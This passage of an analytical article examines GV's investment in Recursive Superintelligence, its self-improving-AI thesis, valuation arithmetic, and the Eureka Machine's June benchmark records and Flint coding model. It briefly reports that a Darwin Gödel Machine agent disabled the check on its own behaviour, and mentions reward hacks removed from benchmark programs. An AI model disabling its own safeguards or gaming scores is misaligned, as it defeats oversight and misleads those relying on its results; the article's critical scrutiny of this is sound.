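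Recursive's team included several of the people who had developed open-ended search. But Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with a stronger language model, and a frontier lab can run such a search on its best model before anyone else has access to it. Recursive's search would have to be good enough to make up for that advantage.

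## May 2026: the evidence and the investment reasoning behind GV's thesis

The Decoder noted that Recursive had published no concrete technical results when it came out of stealth. The Financial Times reported that the company's concept was still in the research phase and untested over long periods, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. GV may have seen private work, but its post cites only earlier work by the founders and their staff. Other evidence was public, and some of it was stronger than what GV cited.

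| GV's claim | What GV cited | Public evidence in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining needs a complement | Nothing | Reasoning training had already supplied one |
| AI can now work on itself | "AI can code" | Strong for writing code, weak for choosing what to research |
| An open-ended system can close the loop | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Large gains on coding tests, but with a language model that never changed |
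| Biology shows that this is possible | The brain and aircraft | Intelligence is physically possible, which leaves the method open |
| This team can do it | Earlier papers and jobs | A strong research record, with nothing yet from Recursive |
| Success in AI research will carry over to other sciences | Nothing | AlphaEvolve had worked on both computing and mathematics, where programs can check the results |

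There was strong evidence that AI could code. In April 2026 Anthropic released more than 800 fixes to its API, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Errors fell a thousandfold, and Anthropic's engineers estimated that the work would have taken four years without AI. Engineers can easily count errors in a running service and can usually tell whether a fix worked, but research on new training methods seldom gives such clear feedback.

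Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about what AI's growing role in the laboratories' research meant. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Socher had been more careful than GV. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quoted his line about AI and code, followed by his claim that AI could automate the scientific method "if you can close that loop in a correct way". GV repeated the line but left out the condition, writing that the loop "can be closed".

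GV's most distinctive claim, that the system would find its own limitations and write its own benchmarks, had the least support. The Darwin Gödel Machine used benchmarks that people had written. A closer precedent is Automated Capability Discovery, a 2025 method that Clune developed with Cong Lu and Shengran Hu, who have since joined Recursive. It searches for surprising abilities and failures in leading models. GV does not mention this method, though it would have helped GV's argument. But a system that finds a weakness must still decide whether the weakness matters and whether the new test measures that weakness properly.

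### What GV left undefined

GV never defined "true reasoning", so no experiment could show whether a model has it. Amplify Partners made the more testable claim that today's agents are "incapable of discovering new knowledge" because they improve by raising their scores on tasks that people have set. Amplify argued that solving an unsolved problem requires models to pose their own questions, receive rewards for interesting results as well as correct ones, and work in teams that learn from one another.

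AlphaEvolve's new way of multiplying matrices is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim. A narrower form still holds, which is that the systems of May 2026 could find new answers but people still chose most of the questions. It is uncertain whether relying on people for questions was the main obstacle to progress. A laboratory that already has more good questions than it has the chips to test would gain little from an AI that suggests more.

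The post also lacks a milestone, a date and a compute budget. Recursive apparently had a milestone. *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M at $4.65bn valuation to build self-improving AI*, daily.dev's summary of a Next Web article, mentions a "Level 1" autonomous training system planned for mid-2026 but does not explain what Level 1 would require. Without a numerical milestone, GV could still describe the thesis as on track even if Recursive missed every early goal.

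On safety, GV cites the founders' work on rainbow teaming and their "commitment to safety". Clune is more forthcoming about the risks, writing that open-ended algorithms carry unique ones because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them. Socher is more optimistic. He told Thought Economics that if any system can be attacked in only a finite number of ways, and AI makes each attack easy to try, defenders can run all the attacks themselves and fix the weaknesses they find.

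That argument assumes that defenders get the technology at least as early as attackers, and that repairing a weakness is about as easy as finding it. It also concerns people who misuse AI, whereas a self-improving system might disable its own safeguards. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed this on a small scale when one agent disabled the check on its own behaviour. GV wrote that Recursive's system would improve itself "safely" but described no mechanism to stop it from doing the same.

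### Brains, aircraft and compilers

The human brain runs on 20 watts, so running it for 20 years takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. GV uses the figure to show how much room AI has to improve. The comparison is fair for that purpose because the brain is a physical system, and it does all its work on very little power.

However, the 20 watts only run a brain that evolution had already designed, whereas Recursive has to pay for the search for a design. For illustration, a million such brains running for a million years would use about 175,000 terawatt-hours, more than five times the electricity the world now generates in a year. Evolution took much longer than a million years. Socher starts his own account of it about three and a half billion years ago, although GV wrote that the brain evolved "over millennia".

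Recursive would not have to repeat all this. Its search starts with language models that have learned from human culture and that edit programs by making informed guesses rather than random mutations. The search could therefore take far less computation than evolution did, but the brain's existence doesn't show how much less. It also doesn't show that AI will exceed human intelligence, since the brain is only an example of intelligence at the human level.

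GV uses an analogy with aircraft to cover that gap. Aircraft fly faster than birds, but they can't feed themselves, heal a damaged wing or reproduce. People built machines that were better in the respects they cared about, and AI may follow the same pattern, far ahead in some abilities and behind in others. GV credits the success of aircraft to an understanding of aerodynamics. Socher gives a more complicated history in his talk, in which the application sometimes comes before the theory.

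The comparison with aircraft also lacks recursive self-improvement, the feature that matters most to the thesis. Engineers designed each generation of aircraft, whereas the thesis depends on AI systems that design their successors and get better at doing so.

GV had used the same flight analogy for a different company. *Better Wings*, GV's post on its investment in the research company Flapping Airplanes, praises a team that is "building a different airframe" for AI. Flapping Airplanes is looking for new approaches that do not depend on ever larger clusters of chips, and the post does not mention a system that rewrites itself. If the history of flight supports both investments equally well, it gives no reason to prefer either method.

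USVC, a fund that sells shares to the public, offers a better analogy in *Investing in Recursive*. It compares Recursive's system to the compiler, which translates human-readable code into machine instructions. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand. With compilers, they worked faster and attempted more ambitious software.

Unlike aircraft, compilers can work on themselves. Suppose an old compiler produces slow programs, and engineers write a new one that produces programs twice as fast. They first translate the new compiler with the old one, so it runs slowly. They then use it to translate itself, and the resulting version runs twice as fast. A third round changes nothing, because the faster version produces exactly the same translations as the slower one. The gain came from the engineers' design, and translating the compiler with itself applied that gain only once. For Recursive's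 loop to continue, each version would have to find better designs as well as run faster.

### What "50,000 PhDs" could mean

GV puts the company's first goal in quotation marks and gives no unit. Measured as labour, the goal is 100 million hours a year, if each of 50,000 researchers works 2,000 hours. An AI can run for all 8,760 hours of the year. If it also works five times as fast as a person, one copy does about 22 researcher-years of work annually, and about 2,300 copies reach the target. This assumes that each copy's work is as good as a trained researcher's, and the number of copies is no evidence of that.

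A second interpretation concerns the speed of progress. If a laboratory of 500 researchers gained the equivalent of 50,000, its research labour would grow a hundredfold. With the earlier growth model's allowance for duplicated work (λ = 0.6), progress would become about 16 times as fast if the supply of chips grew in proportion. If the chips stayed fixed and labour had only a third of the weight in research effort, effort would rise 4.6-fold and progress would become about 2.5 times as fast. The same "50,000 PhDs" could therefore describe a transformation of the field or a large but fairly ordinary productivity gain.

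Recursive's budget makes the second case relevant. In July 2026 it signed a multi-year, $410 million computing contract with AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Divided among 50,000 simulated researchers, that is $8,200 each for the whole contract, which would have to pay for running the AI researcher as well as its experiments. One full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

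Recursive could make the goal measurable by giving its system and human teams of different sizes the same research problem, chips and deadline. The system's score would be the size of the human team that does equally well. Nobody can assemble 50,000 researchers for such a test, so the company would have to extrapolate from smaller teams. It should also use several kinds of problem, because 50,000 copies of one model may share blind spots and would have less varied ideas than 50,000 people with different training. Open-ended search is partly an attempt to make the system's ideas more varied.

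### Socher's case for a different method

In a launch interview with TechCrunch, which NDTV summarised, Socher presented open-endedness as the company's distinguishing method and explained it through biology. One organism adapts, others adapt in response, and this can keep producing complexity for a very long time. His example was rainbow teaming, which NDTV describes as two AI systems that evolve together, with one constantly probing the other for weaknesses.

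This example is weaker than it sounds, because only the attacking prompts evolve during the search. POET fits Socher's description better, since its obstacle courses and walkers change together.

Socher also kept to his strict definition of RSI. He said that asking one AI to improve another is merely improvement, and that the whole process must run automatically. AlphaEvolve did not meet that standard because people chose its problems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not because it could not retrain its language model.

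The strict definition is also expensive to satisfy, because a system that can change everything about itself must sometimes repeat its pretraining. Epoch AI's example of a large model cost $200 million to pretrain, so Recursive's entire AWS contract would pay for about two generations of that size, with nothing left for experiments. Recursive could save most of this money by starting from another developer's open model or working on small models, but it would then have to show that the improvements also work on frontier models.

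A stronger reason for the project is a pattern Socher sees in his own field, similar to the one Clune had pointed to in computer vision. In the early 2010s, language researchers spent much of their time choosing by hand which features of a text a program should consider. Neural networks learned to do that, and researchers turned to designing the networks. Then a general design replaced much of that work, and people turned to writing prompts. Socher told Thought Economics that self-improvement is the next level, "and maybe last". He has some standing to make the prediction because his 2018 paper proposed using one model for many language tasks, an approach that later became standard, though reviewers rejected the paper.

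The pattern supports the expectation that AI will take over more of the research, but it gives less support to the word "last". At every earlier step, people moved up to a new kind of manual work, and they may now move up to setting goals and checking results. The earlier steps also had faster feedback than automated research does. When a network learns features from labelled examples, the error in each answer can be measured immediately, while a research idea may need days of training before anyone knows whether it helped.

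Socher told TechCrunch that consumer products would arrive within quarters, but told the New York Times that the technology itself would take years. Both could be true if the early products do not depend on full self-improvement. He also rejected the label "neolab", a term for AI start-ups that put research before products. He expected computing power to become humanity's main tool once RSI works, so people would have to choose which disease to cure first. If he is right, whoever owned the most chips would have the greatest advantage, and Recursive did not own the most.

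### Other backers' reasons

GV's S-curve argument was only one of several reasons investors gave. USVC argues that AI was limited first by data, then by computing power, and now by a shortage of researchers who can think of experiments, run them and interpret the results. Unlike GV's argument, this one would justify automating research even if pretraining were improving as fast as ever. But it depends on chips no longer being the main constraint, and Recursive committed an amount equal to 63% of its funding round to a single computing contract.

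The investment firm DCVC argues more briefly that evolution produced human intelligence through powerful, open-ended processes, and that computer scientists could not use those methods until now. DCVC does not say what changed, but the most likely answer is the language model. If so, the new method grew out of pretraining and will probably keep benefiting from it.

Amplify gives the best reasons for starting with AI research. Code is the most accessible material for an AI to work on, and progress there compounds. If a problem in biology needs a new learning algorithm, a system that is good at AI research can invent one. Recursive co-founder Tim Rocktäschel had led research on open-endedness and self-improvement at Google DeepMind, so Amplify goes too far when it writes that mainstream laboratories had not systematically prioritised this kind of work.

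These posts are not independent assessments, because several investors evidently heard much the same pitch before reaching the same decision. Recursive's launch statement, as Chowdhry (2026) paraphrased it in *Recursive*, already included the points about open-ended algorithms and the evolutionary origin of human intelligence. USVC repeats the 50,000 PhDs, the Eureka machine and GV's three examples from other sciences.

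Nvidia and AMD had an additional reason to invest. The Next Web (2026) interpreted their stakes as a sign that they expected self-improving AI to create demand for chips in the near future. A chipmaker can earn money from a laboratory's experiments even if every experiment fails, so its investment is weaker evidence about the odds of success than GV's.

GV's posts make the case for individual companies and do not add up to a single forecast about AI, so its other investments affect how much weight to put on its view of pretraining. In its Recursive post, GV describes pretraining as "unlocking massive capabilities" and needing a complement. *Better Wings* calls the same method a "scale orthodoxy" and says the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster". In January 2026, GV also joined the funding round of Humans&, whose models are meant to speed up collaboration and online research (SiliconANGLE,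 2026). A fund can sensibly back all three companies because it needs only one of them to do very well.

A common argument for neolabs is that they have the freedom and capital to explore ideas that incumbents are not pursuing. Yvonne Likomanova of Radical Ventures, which invests in AI, makes this argument in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*. It fits Flapping Airplanes better than Recursive, because by May 2026 the incumbents were openly pursuing automated AI research and OpenAI had set dates for it.

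### How a fund can back an idea it thinks will fail

An investor who puts $100 million into a start-up can lose $100 million but can gain many times that amount. The investment may therefore be worthwhile even if the start-up will probably fail. If failure returns nothing, the lowest acceptable probability of success is

p = m × P / (V × (1 − d))

where m is the average return the investor requires, P the company's valuation at the time of investment, V its value if it succeeds, and d the dilution, the fraction by which later sales of new shares shrink the investor's stake.

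As an illustration, suppose a fund requires a fivefold return, which is about 17% a year over ten years, and expects 60% dilution. Recursive's valuation was $4.65 billion including the new money, since The Decoder reported $4 billion before the investment. If success means a company worth $1 trillion, the sum is

5 × 4.65 / (1,000 × 0.4) = 0.058, or about 6%.

A fund that invests $100 million gets 2.15% of Recursive, which later rounds dilute to 0.86%. If the company becomes worth $1 trillion, the stake is worth $8.6 billion, or 86 times the investment. A 6% chance of an 86-fold return has about the same expected value as a certain fivefold return.

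The result depends heavily on how large the success would be:

| Value if Recursive succeeds | 40% dilution | 60% dilution | 80% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 39% | 58% | Impossible |
| $300 billion | 13% | 19% | 39% |
| $1 trillion | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| $3 trillion | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Neither GV nor Recursive has published figures of this kind, but the reasoning resembles USVC's. USVC called the price "extraordinary" for a young company with no publicly available product, and said it invested mainly because of the potential outcome if the thesis was right. Someone who thought Recursive had a 94% chance of failing could have made the same investment and written the same post. GV's investment is therefore weak evidence that the thesis is probably true.

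The 6% is the combined probability that self-improving AI works within the life of the investment, that Recursive is among the first to make it work, and that the company keeps much of the profit. If a fund gives the first condition a 50% chance, the other two must both hold in about 12% of the cases where the technology works.

A company that needs this much computing will probably dilute its early investors heavily. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reported that Recursive called the AWS contract the smallest it would sign. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 alone was about 22 times as large. If Recursive raises money four more times and sells a fifth of the company each time, its early investors' stakes will shrink by 59%.

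Funds deal with low odds by making many investments. With 17 independent investments that each have a 6% chance of success, a fund can expect about one success, though it still has a roughly 36% chance of none. GV's 400 active companies provide a good deal of protection, but its investments in new AI laboratories are less independent than they look. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report, attributes the boom in RSI start-ups to investors' anxiety that the returns to scaling are diminishing. If larger training runs keep producing gains, all these laboratories could fall behind at once.

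### Was the price reasonable?

Recursive had fewer than 30 employees, so investors valued it at more than $155 million per person. Supporters of the price could point out that the company had nearly nothing to value except its people. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2020) and found that they see the management team as somewhat more important than the product or technology. GV's view that great companies are "human capital companies at their core" is therefore common in its industry.

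The price was also normal for this kind of company in 2026, though the whole market could still have been overpriced. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, was valued at $5.1 billion with no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. Recursive's round was heavily oversubscribed, and The Decoder reported before the launch that it might reach $1 billion.

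Huxiu, writing in October, gives the critics' main objection, that no company had made the loop work. This was true in May. Huxiu added that even Recursive had produced no verifiable results, which overlooks the results the company published in June. Supporters can answer the main objection by saying that a company with a proven loop would cost far more than $4.65 billion, so an investor who wants the low price has to accept the lack of proof.

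The harder objection is that competitors may copy Recursive's invention. Even if Recursive became the foundation for discovery in most fields, as USVC wrote it could, much of the value could go to others. Three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve appeared within months of its announcement. If rivals could copy Recursive's method just as quickly, a $100 billion outcome might be more realistic than $1 trillion, and the investment would need a 58% chance of success. That probability is very hard to justify for a company that has published no results and competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

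Investors might also profit before anyone knows whether the idea works. Huxiu reports that Mirendil, another start-up in the field, went from a $1 billion valuation to talks at $5 billion in one quarter. An early investor able to sell at the higher price would make a large gain. This is another reason not to treat the size of a funding round as a forecast of whether the idea will work.

### Alphabet on both sides

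Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and, as GV's only source of capital, also funded Recursive, which wants to overtake DeepMind. The investment would be a hedge, paying out when the rest of Alphabet's business did badly, if Recursive achieved self-improvement and Google did not. If Google DeepMind, which was making its own bet on RSI, also succeeded, Alphabet would hardly need the protection.

The stake is also too small to protect Alphabet much. GV has not disclosed how much it invested, but if it put in $200 million, 60% dilution would reduce its share from 4.3% to 1.7%. If Recursive were then worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth about $17 billion. That would be a superb venture return, but it would offset less than 2% of a $1 trillion fall in Alphabet's own value.

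The potential for a conflict of interest is more serious. Recursive has to tell its investors something about its plans, and one of those investors, GV, belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, a competitor. GV also offers to connect its start-ups with Google and other Alphabet companies, which is useful to most founders but awkward for one whose company competes with DeepMind. Alphabet, meanwhile, is helping to fund a laboratory that hired one of its research leaders. GV's independence reduces these problems, and there is no public evidence that GV passed information in either direction.

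GV also backs Alphabet's own businesses, including the self-driving company Waymo, as GV's *From Moonshot to Main Street* explains, so a deliberate strategy against Google DeepMind seems unlikely. Recursive's choice of AWS is further evidence of GV's independence from Alphabet. If Alphabet had wanted to use the investment to win business for Google Cloud, the $410 million contract that went to Amazon would have been an obvious contract to seek. Ineffable, however, chose Google Cloud, according to Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*.

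GV's investment in Recursive Superintelligence is best described as an ordinary venture investment with a possible conflict of interest. It is little evidence of whether Alphabet thinks gains from pretraining are running out, because GV makes its own decisions and Google DeepMind decides how to train Gemini.

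## June to October 2026: what Recursive's system produced

Recursive published its first results on 11 June 2026, four weeks after it came out of stealth. The company reported that its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, had set records on three public tests. In October it released Flint, a coding model that the system had helped build.

### How the Eureka Machine searches

The Eureka Machine proposes, codes, tests and checks changes along many lines of research at once. Each result helps it choose the next experiment, and it combines changes from different lines when they look promising.

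A combination of changes needs its own experiment because the separate gains may not add up. Suppose a new training schedule lowers a model's error by 0.004 and a new architecture lowers it by 0.003. If both mainly help the model learn common phrases sooner, together they might lower the error by only 0.005.

A search this large will also turn up false improvements. Training starts from random numbers, so the same program gets a slightly different score each time. If the system tries 300 changes that do nothing, the luckiest will probably look almost three standard deviations better than average. Repeating the promising runs with new random numbers exposes most of these flukes, but not reward hacks, which raise the score every time, so the system has to check for those separately.

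Recursive chose tests that suit this process. All three give clear scores quickly, with fairly little variation between runs, and their scoring programs can be hardened against cheating. Most research on frontier models has none of these advantages.

### The three June records

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied the public baseline for one of the tests. In his autoresearch project, a coding agent repeatedly edits the program that trains NanoChat, a small language model, and keeps the changes that help. Each training run lasts five minutes on one GPU (the type of chip most used for AI), so at most 288 fit into a day. In a later public project, autoresearch@home, dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the same task, which gave Recursive a stronger result to beat than Karpathy's single overnight run.

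| Test | What it measures | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Prediction error after five minutes of training, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time needed to train a small model to a fixed error | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average speed score of 235 kernels, where 1 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measures prediction error, like loss, but per byte of text, so researchers can compare models that divide text into different tokens. The fall from 0.9372 to 0.9109 means that the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next byte rose from 52.2% to 53.2%. Before making the comparison, Recursive removed minor reward hacks from the community's best program and tested it with ten sets of random numbers.

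The gain looks larger when measured in training time. Recursive's program matched Karpathy's overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as the community's best program did. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1.3-fold gain equals about three months of the industry's progress, provided it carries over to large models.

The system also started from a plain, much weaker design that lacked the refinements in Karpathy's program. It cut the error from 1.059 to 0.9344, which still beat the community's best. Recursive cautioned that this does not prove the system rediscovered public techniques on its own, because its language models may have learned many of them in training.

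In SOL-ExecBench, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an optimised version written with PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. Recursive's kernels reduced the gap between the best average score and the estimated optimum by 18%, from 0.301 to 0.246. In the July talk, Socher said that the system took a couple of days and that nobody on the team specialised in writing such kernels. The team worked with Nvidia, which hosts the benchmark, to rule out reward hacks. Nvidia is also an investor in Recursive, but the check was still worthwhile because a kernel that skips part of its calculation can look very fast.

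### A table for neighbouring words

One of the biggest gains on NanoChat came from giving the model a better memory for short phrases. When a language model reads "New York", it normally has to learn to look back at "New" to interpret "York". The Eureka Machine added a table that supplies this information more directly:

1. A simple formula turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a row number.
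2. The model looks up that row, which contains numbers learned during training.
3. The network adds those numbers to the information that attention passes on. (Attention is the part of the network that lets each token use earlier ones.)
4. A learned gate sets how much to add.

A second table does the same for groups of three tokens. Engineers call the pairs bigrams, the triplets trigrams and the formula a hash. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 100 million pairs, too many to give each its own row, so the formula assigns unrelated pairs to the same rows. The lookup is much faster than most other ways of using nearby words, which matters when training lasts five minutes.

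Socher presented these tables as a new idea rather than tuned settings. They do change the architecture, but the main idea was already public. In April 2026, METR published a history of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which record 62 had introduced a hashed table of token pairs. That record drew on a 2017 method and on work by DeepSeek. Recursive's version adds triplets and feeds the numbers into a different part of the network, so it is best described as a useful adaptation, which is also how human researchers make many of their improvements.

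The NanoChat result is awkward for GV's word "orthogonal", because the system made pretraining more efficient, at least on a small model. The first product of the supposed new curve was therefore progress on the old one. This fits the idea of self-improvement as an accelerator better than the idea of a separate source of progress.

### How the gains compare with other people's and other agents' work

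In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, an average of about 4.4% per record.

Recursive's improvement of 2.2 seconds, or 2.8%, is smaller than that average, but the average includes early records, when large savings were easier to find. The slides for Socher's talk count 83 human records before Recursive's attempt. If that count is comparable to METR's, the six records set after METR's history ended saved about one second each, and Recursive's improvement was about twice as large as a typical recent one.

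In Amazon's press release, Socher said the system could "outperform years of human optimization". The system beat the time people had reached after two years by 2.2 seconds, but those people had already cut more than 43 minutes, and the result does not show that the system could have found those earlier savings by itself. The exact time is also slightly uncertain, because Recursive's code repository gave 77.3 seconds on different rented machines and listed the official timing as pending.

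AI agents had contributed to the speedrun before Recursive did. METR found four records credited jointly to a person and an agent, each from a different team. One agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but noted that recent human records were not clearly different. Shallow and moderate changes together accounted for a factor of about 21 in the total 31-fold speed-up.

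METR also explained that the leaderboard is hard to interpret because it shows successful ideas without the failures, and because agents may have seen relevant ideas in their training data. The model has only 124 million parameters, so a trick that helps there may be useless at the frontier. Some tricks do transfer, such as the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting weights that began as the speedrun's third record and later helped train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR cites research in which the largest efficiency gains came from methods whose benefits grow with scale. It is unclear whether Recursive's tables become more useful with scale, because a large model may have room to learn common phrases in its ordinary weights.

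Comparing the Eureka Machine with ordinary coding agents on the same kind of problem would be a good test of how special it is. The AI company Prime Intellect ran experiments on a related contest, the optimizer speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. Bakouch (2026, *the era of (auto) research*) calls this closer to research because contestants look for the best method regardless of how long each step takes.

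In May, before Recursive had published anything, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code had both beaten the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with Claude Code reaching 2,930. The two agents used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours across about 10,000 training runs. Setting a record in a small training contest therefore did not require Recursive's system.

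Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* followed with 153 runs by 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access and had to start from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times with random numbers it could not change. The average loss had to be 3.27859 or lower instead of 3.28, so the chance of succeeding by luck was about one in a thousand.

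No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found similar ideas, and the better ones were more careful with their experiments. Weak models rejected an idea after a single unlucky run, or mistook a crash in their own code for a failure of the idea. Strong models repeated borderline experiments and retested old ideas after changing the rest of the program. Fable 5 eventually tried pairs of changes that had each made the result worse on their own, and found some pairs that improved it.

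The choice of scaffold mattered far less than the choice of model, which supports the view that the frontier labs' better models give them an advantage over Recursive. Prime Intellect tried the model Kimi K3 in two scaffolds, and it closed 45.8% of the gap in one and 52.2% in the other. However, the results vary a great deal from run to run, and the Eureka Machine may add more than either scaffold did.

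The Fable 5 run also slowed. It saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, so the daily gain fell from 280 steps to about 37. To avoid such a slowdown, GV's loop would have to improve the researcher as well.

### Socher's next S-curve and the computing it needs

At the AI Engineer World's Fair on 1 July, Socher said that RSI "could be that next big" S-curve, layered on top of earlier ones. He presented the June results as evidence that such a system could work. But he described research on a small NanoChat model as at most a weak form of RSI and said it is "not actual RSI".

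Those statements are compatible if the June records are a first step. But the records don't show a new S-curve, which would require at least several measurements of how the system's research ability changed as Recursive put more effort into it. The June tests gave one result per problem, from roughly one version of the system. Socher also argued that AI is far from the upper bounds of intelligence, but that does not show that Recursive's method can approach them.

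Four weeks later Recursive signed its $410 million agreement with AWS. The June experiments were far too cheap to need that much. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a five-minute training run costs 25 cents, so $410 million would pay for more than 1.6 billion of these runs, but only 410 experiments at $1 million each. The size of the contract is therefore evidence that Recursive expects to run much larger experiments, to train models, or both.

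Jason Bennett, an AWS vice president, said in the press release that "every research loop generates the next experiment" and that AWS would let Recursive run loops in parallel, turning months of sequential research into days. This works for independent experiments. On 100 GPUs, 100 separate five-minute tests take five minutes instead of more than eight hours. More GPUs let the Eureka Machine try more branches at once, but if each test in a branch has to build on the last, 100 tests still take more than eight hours.

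### How the system helped to build Flint

Flint was a harder test than the June benchmarks because the result was a complete model that people could use. Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, published on 21 October 2026, says a small team of people and agents built the model from scratch in under four months. Anyone may download, use and modify the weights for free.

Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many smaller networks and uses only a few at a time. It uses 2.5 billion of its 40 billion parameters for each token, which makes it fast on a laptop, where reading weights from memory takes much of the time. The Eureka Machine worked on nearly every part of Flint's development, including the training data, optimizers and training recipes. Recursive gives the most detail about three parts.

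The system started from an architecture with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active. It tried different sizes and arrangements of experts and predicted that the final design, with 2.5 billion active parameters, would offer the best combination of speed and coding ability. With fewer active parameters, the computer reads a sixth fewer weights for each token. Using predictions also avoids training every candidate to the end, which is one way to reduce the high cost of experiments on models.

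**Quantization** means storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Against common practice, the Eureka Machine also reduced Flint's output layer, which scores the possible next tokens, to 4 bits. Suppose that layer has 300 million of the 2.5 billion active weights. If it stayed at 16 bits while the rest were at 4, the computer would read 1.7 gigabytes per token. With all the weights at 4 bits, it would read 1.25 gigabytes, about a quarter less.

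The compressed model lost some accuracy, so the system added another training stage. It had the compressed model write responses in advance, then trained it on those responses with the 16-bit version as the teacher. The system selected the examples itself. This method needed almost half as many training steps as the usual one, and the final model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit version.

At 16 bits, Flint's 39.8 billion weights would take up about 80 gigabytes. *Recursive Flint in Ollama braucht mehr als 16 GB RAM* lists the standard download at 23 gigabytes, which is 71% smaller and matches the reduction Socher gave. The download is still too large for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

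The system wrote specialised code, known as kernels, for Apple and Nvidia chips. Producing a token normally requires running a long series of small programs, and some time is lost between them. The Eureka Machine merged the whole series into one program for Apple's M4 and M5 chips. Flint produces more than 125 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia measured a 55% speed-up from the new code on its RTX Spark machines, without any change to the model.

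Flint scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Recursive reports that Flint leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on these tests. It also rivals models with 25 to 40 billion parameters that use all of them for every token, while running more than five times as fast.

Flint is not a frontier model, and Recursive advises users to break complex tasks into smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 77.3% on the previous version of Terminal-Bench in February. But a small team produced one of the best models of its size within four months, which is a substantial achievement and much stronger evidence for the company than a faster NanoGPT run.

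For version 1.1, Recursive trained Flint further on using tools, because coding agents fail if the model writes a command in the wrong format. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud*, the share of tasks Flint completed inside Claude Code rose from 67% to 93.5%.

### What people contributed

Recursive decided that Flint should be a fast coding model for laptops and chose the benchmarks it should do well on. It is less clear how people and the Eureka Machine divided the remaining work. The company said in its announcement that the system "helped develop" nearly every part. According to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido casi* (2026), Socher went further in an interview with Wired, saying that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process.

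An engineer could accurately say that AI helped after asking it to test 20 designs and choosing one, or after leaving it alone for a month and accepting its design. The second case would be much closer to GV's thesis. A log of who proposed and approved each major change, and how often people had to intervene, would help distinguish the two.

The four-month figure also lacks a comparison. Other developers already used coding agents, so judging the Eureka Machine requires an estimate of how long the same team would have needed with the same chips and an ordinary agent such as Claude Code. If the team would have needed five months, the Eureka Machine is a modest improvement on tools that anyone can buy, but if it would have needed two years, Recursive has a large advantage.

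### Has the system built a better version of itself?

The results so far fall short of the system that GV described. In June the Eureka Machine worked on problems and scores that other people had created. With Flint it took on a much wider range of tasks and selected some of its training examples, but it still worked towards a product and benchmarks that Recursive had chosen. Neither result shows the system rewriting its own research software.

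Flint could become part of a self-improvement loop if it replaced a model inside the Eureka Machine and made the machine better at research. Recursive has not reported such a result. Flint also does not look like the obvious choice, since the company designed it to run on laptops and the most capable models did best in Prime Intellect's tests. A fast, cheap model could still be useful for routine steps, such as writing test code, and leave more money for experiments.

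The June kernels suggest another possible loop, in which the Eureka Machine speeds up its own training runs and uses the computing time saved to run more experiments. But faster kernels on a leaderboard are not evidence that it has done this.

Recursive's own description is consistent with this reading. The company calls Flint a starting point and says it is building "a research process that improves with each model it produces". Socher told Wired that the goal is still full RSI, supervised by people who can interrupt it.

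To test for the missing self-improvement step, Recursive could give the June and October versions of the Eureka Machine the same new problem, chips and deadline. If the October version did better, the company would still need to show that the improvement came from changes made by the June version, rather than from Recursive's engineers or a newer model bought from another laboratory. One such success would demonstrate recursive self-improvement, but it would not show that the improvement was accelerating.

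## June to December 2026: how far the frontier labs got, and how their approach differs

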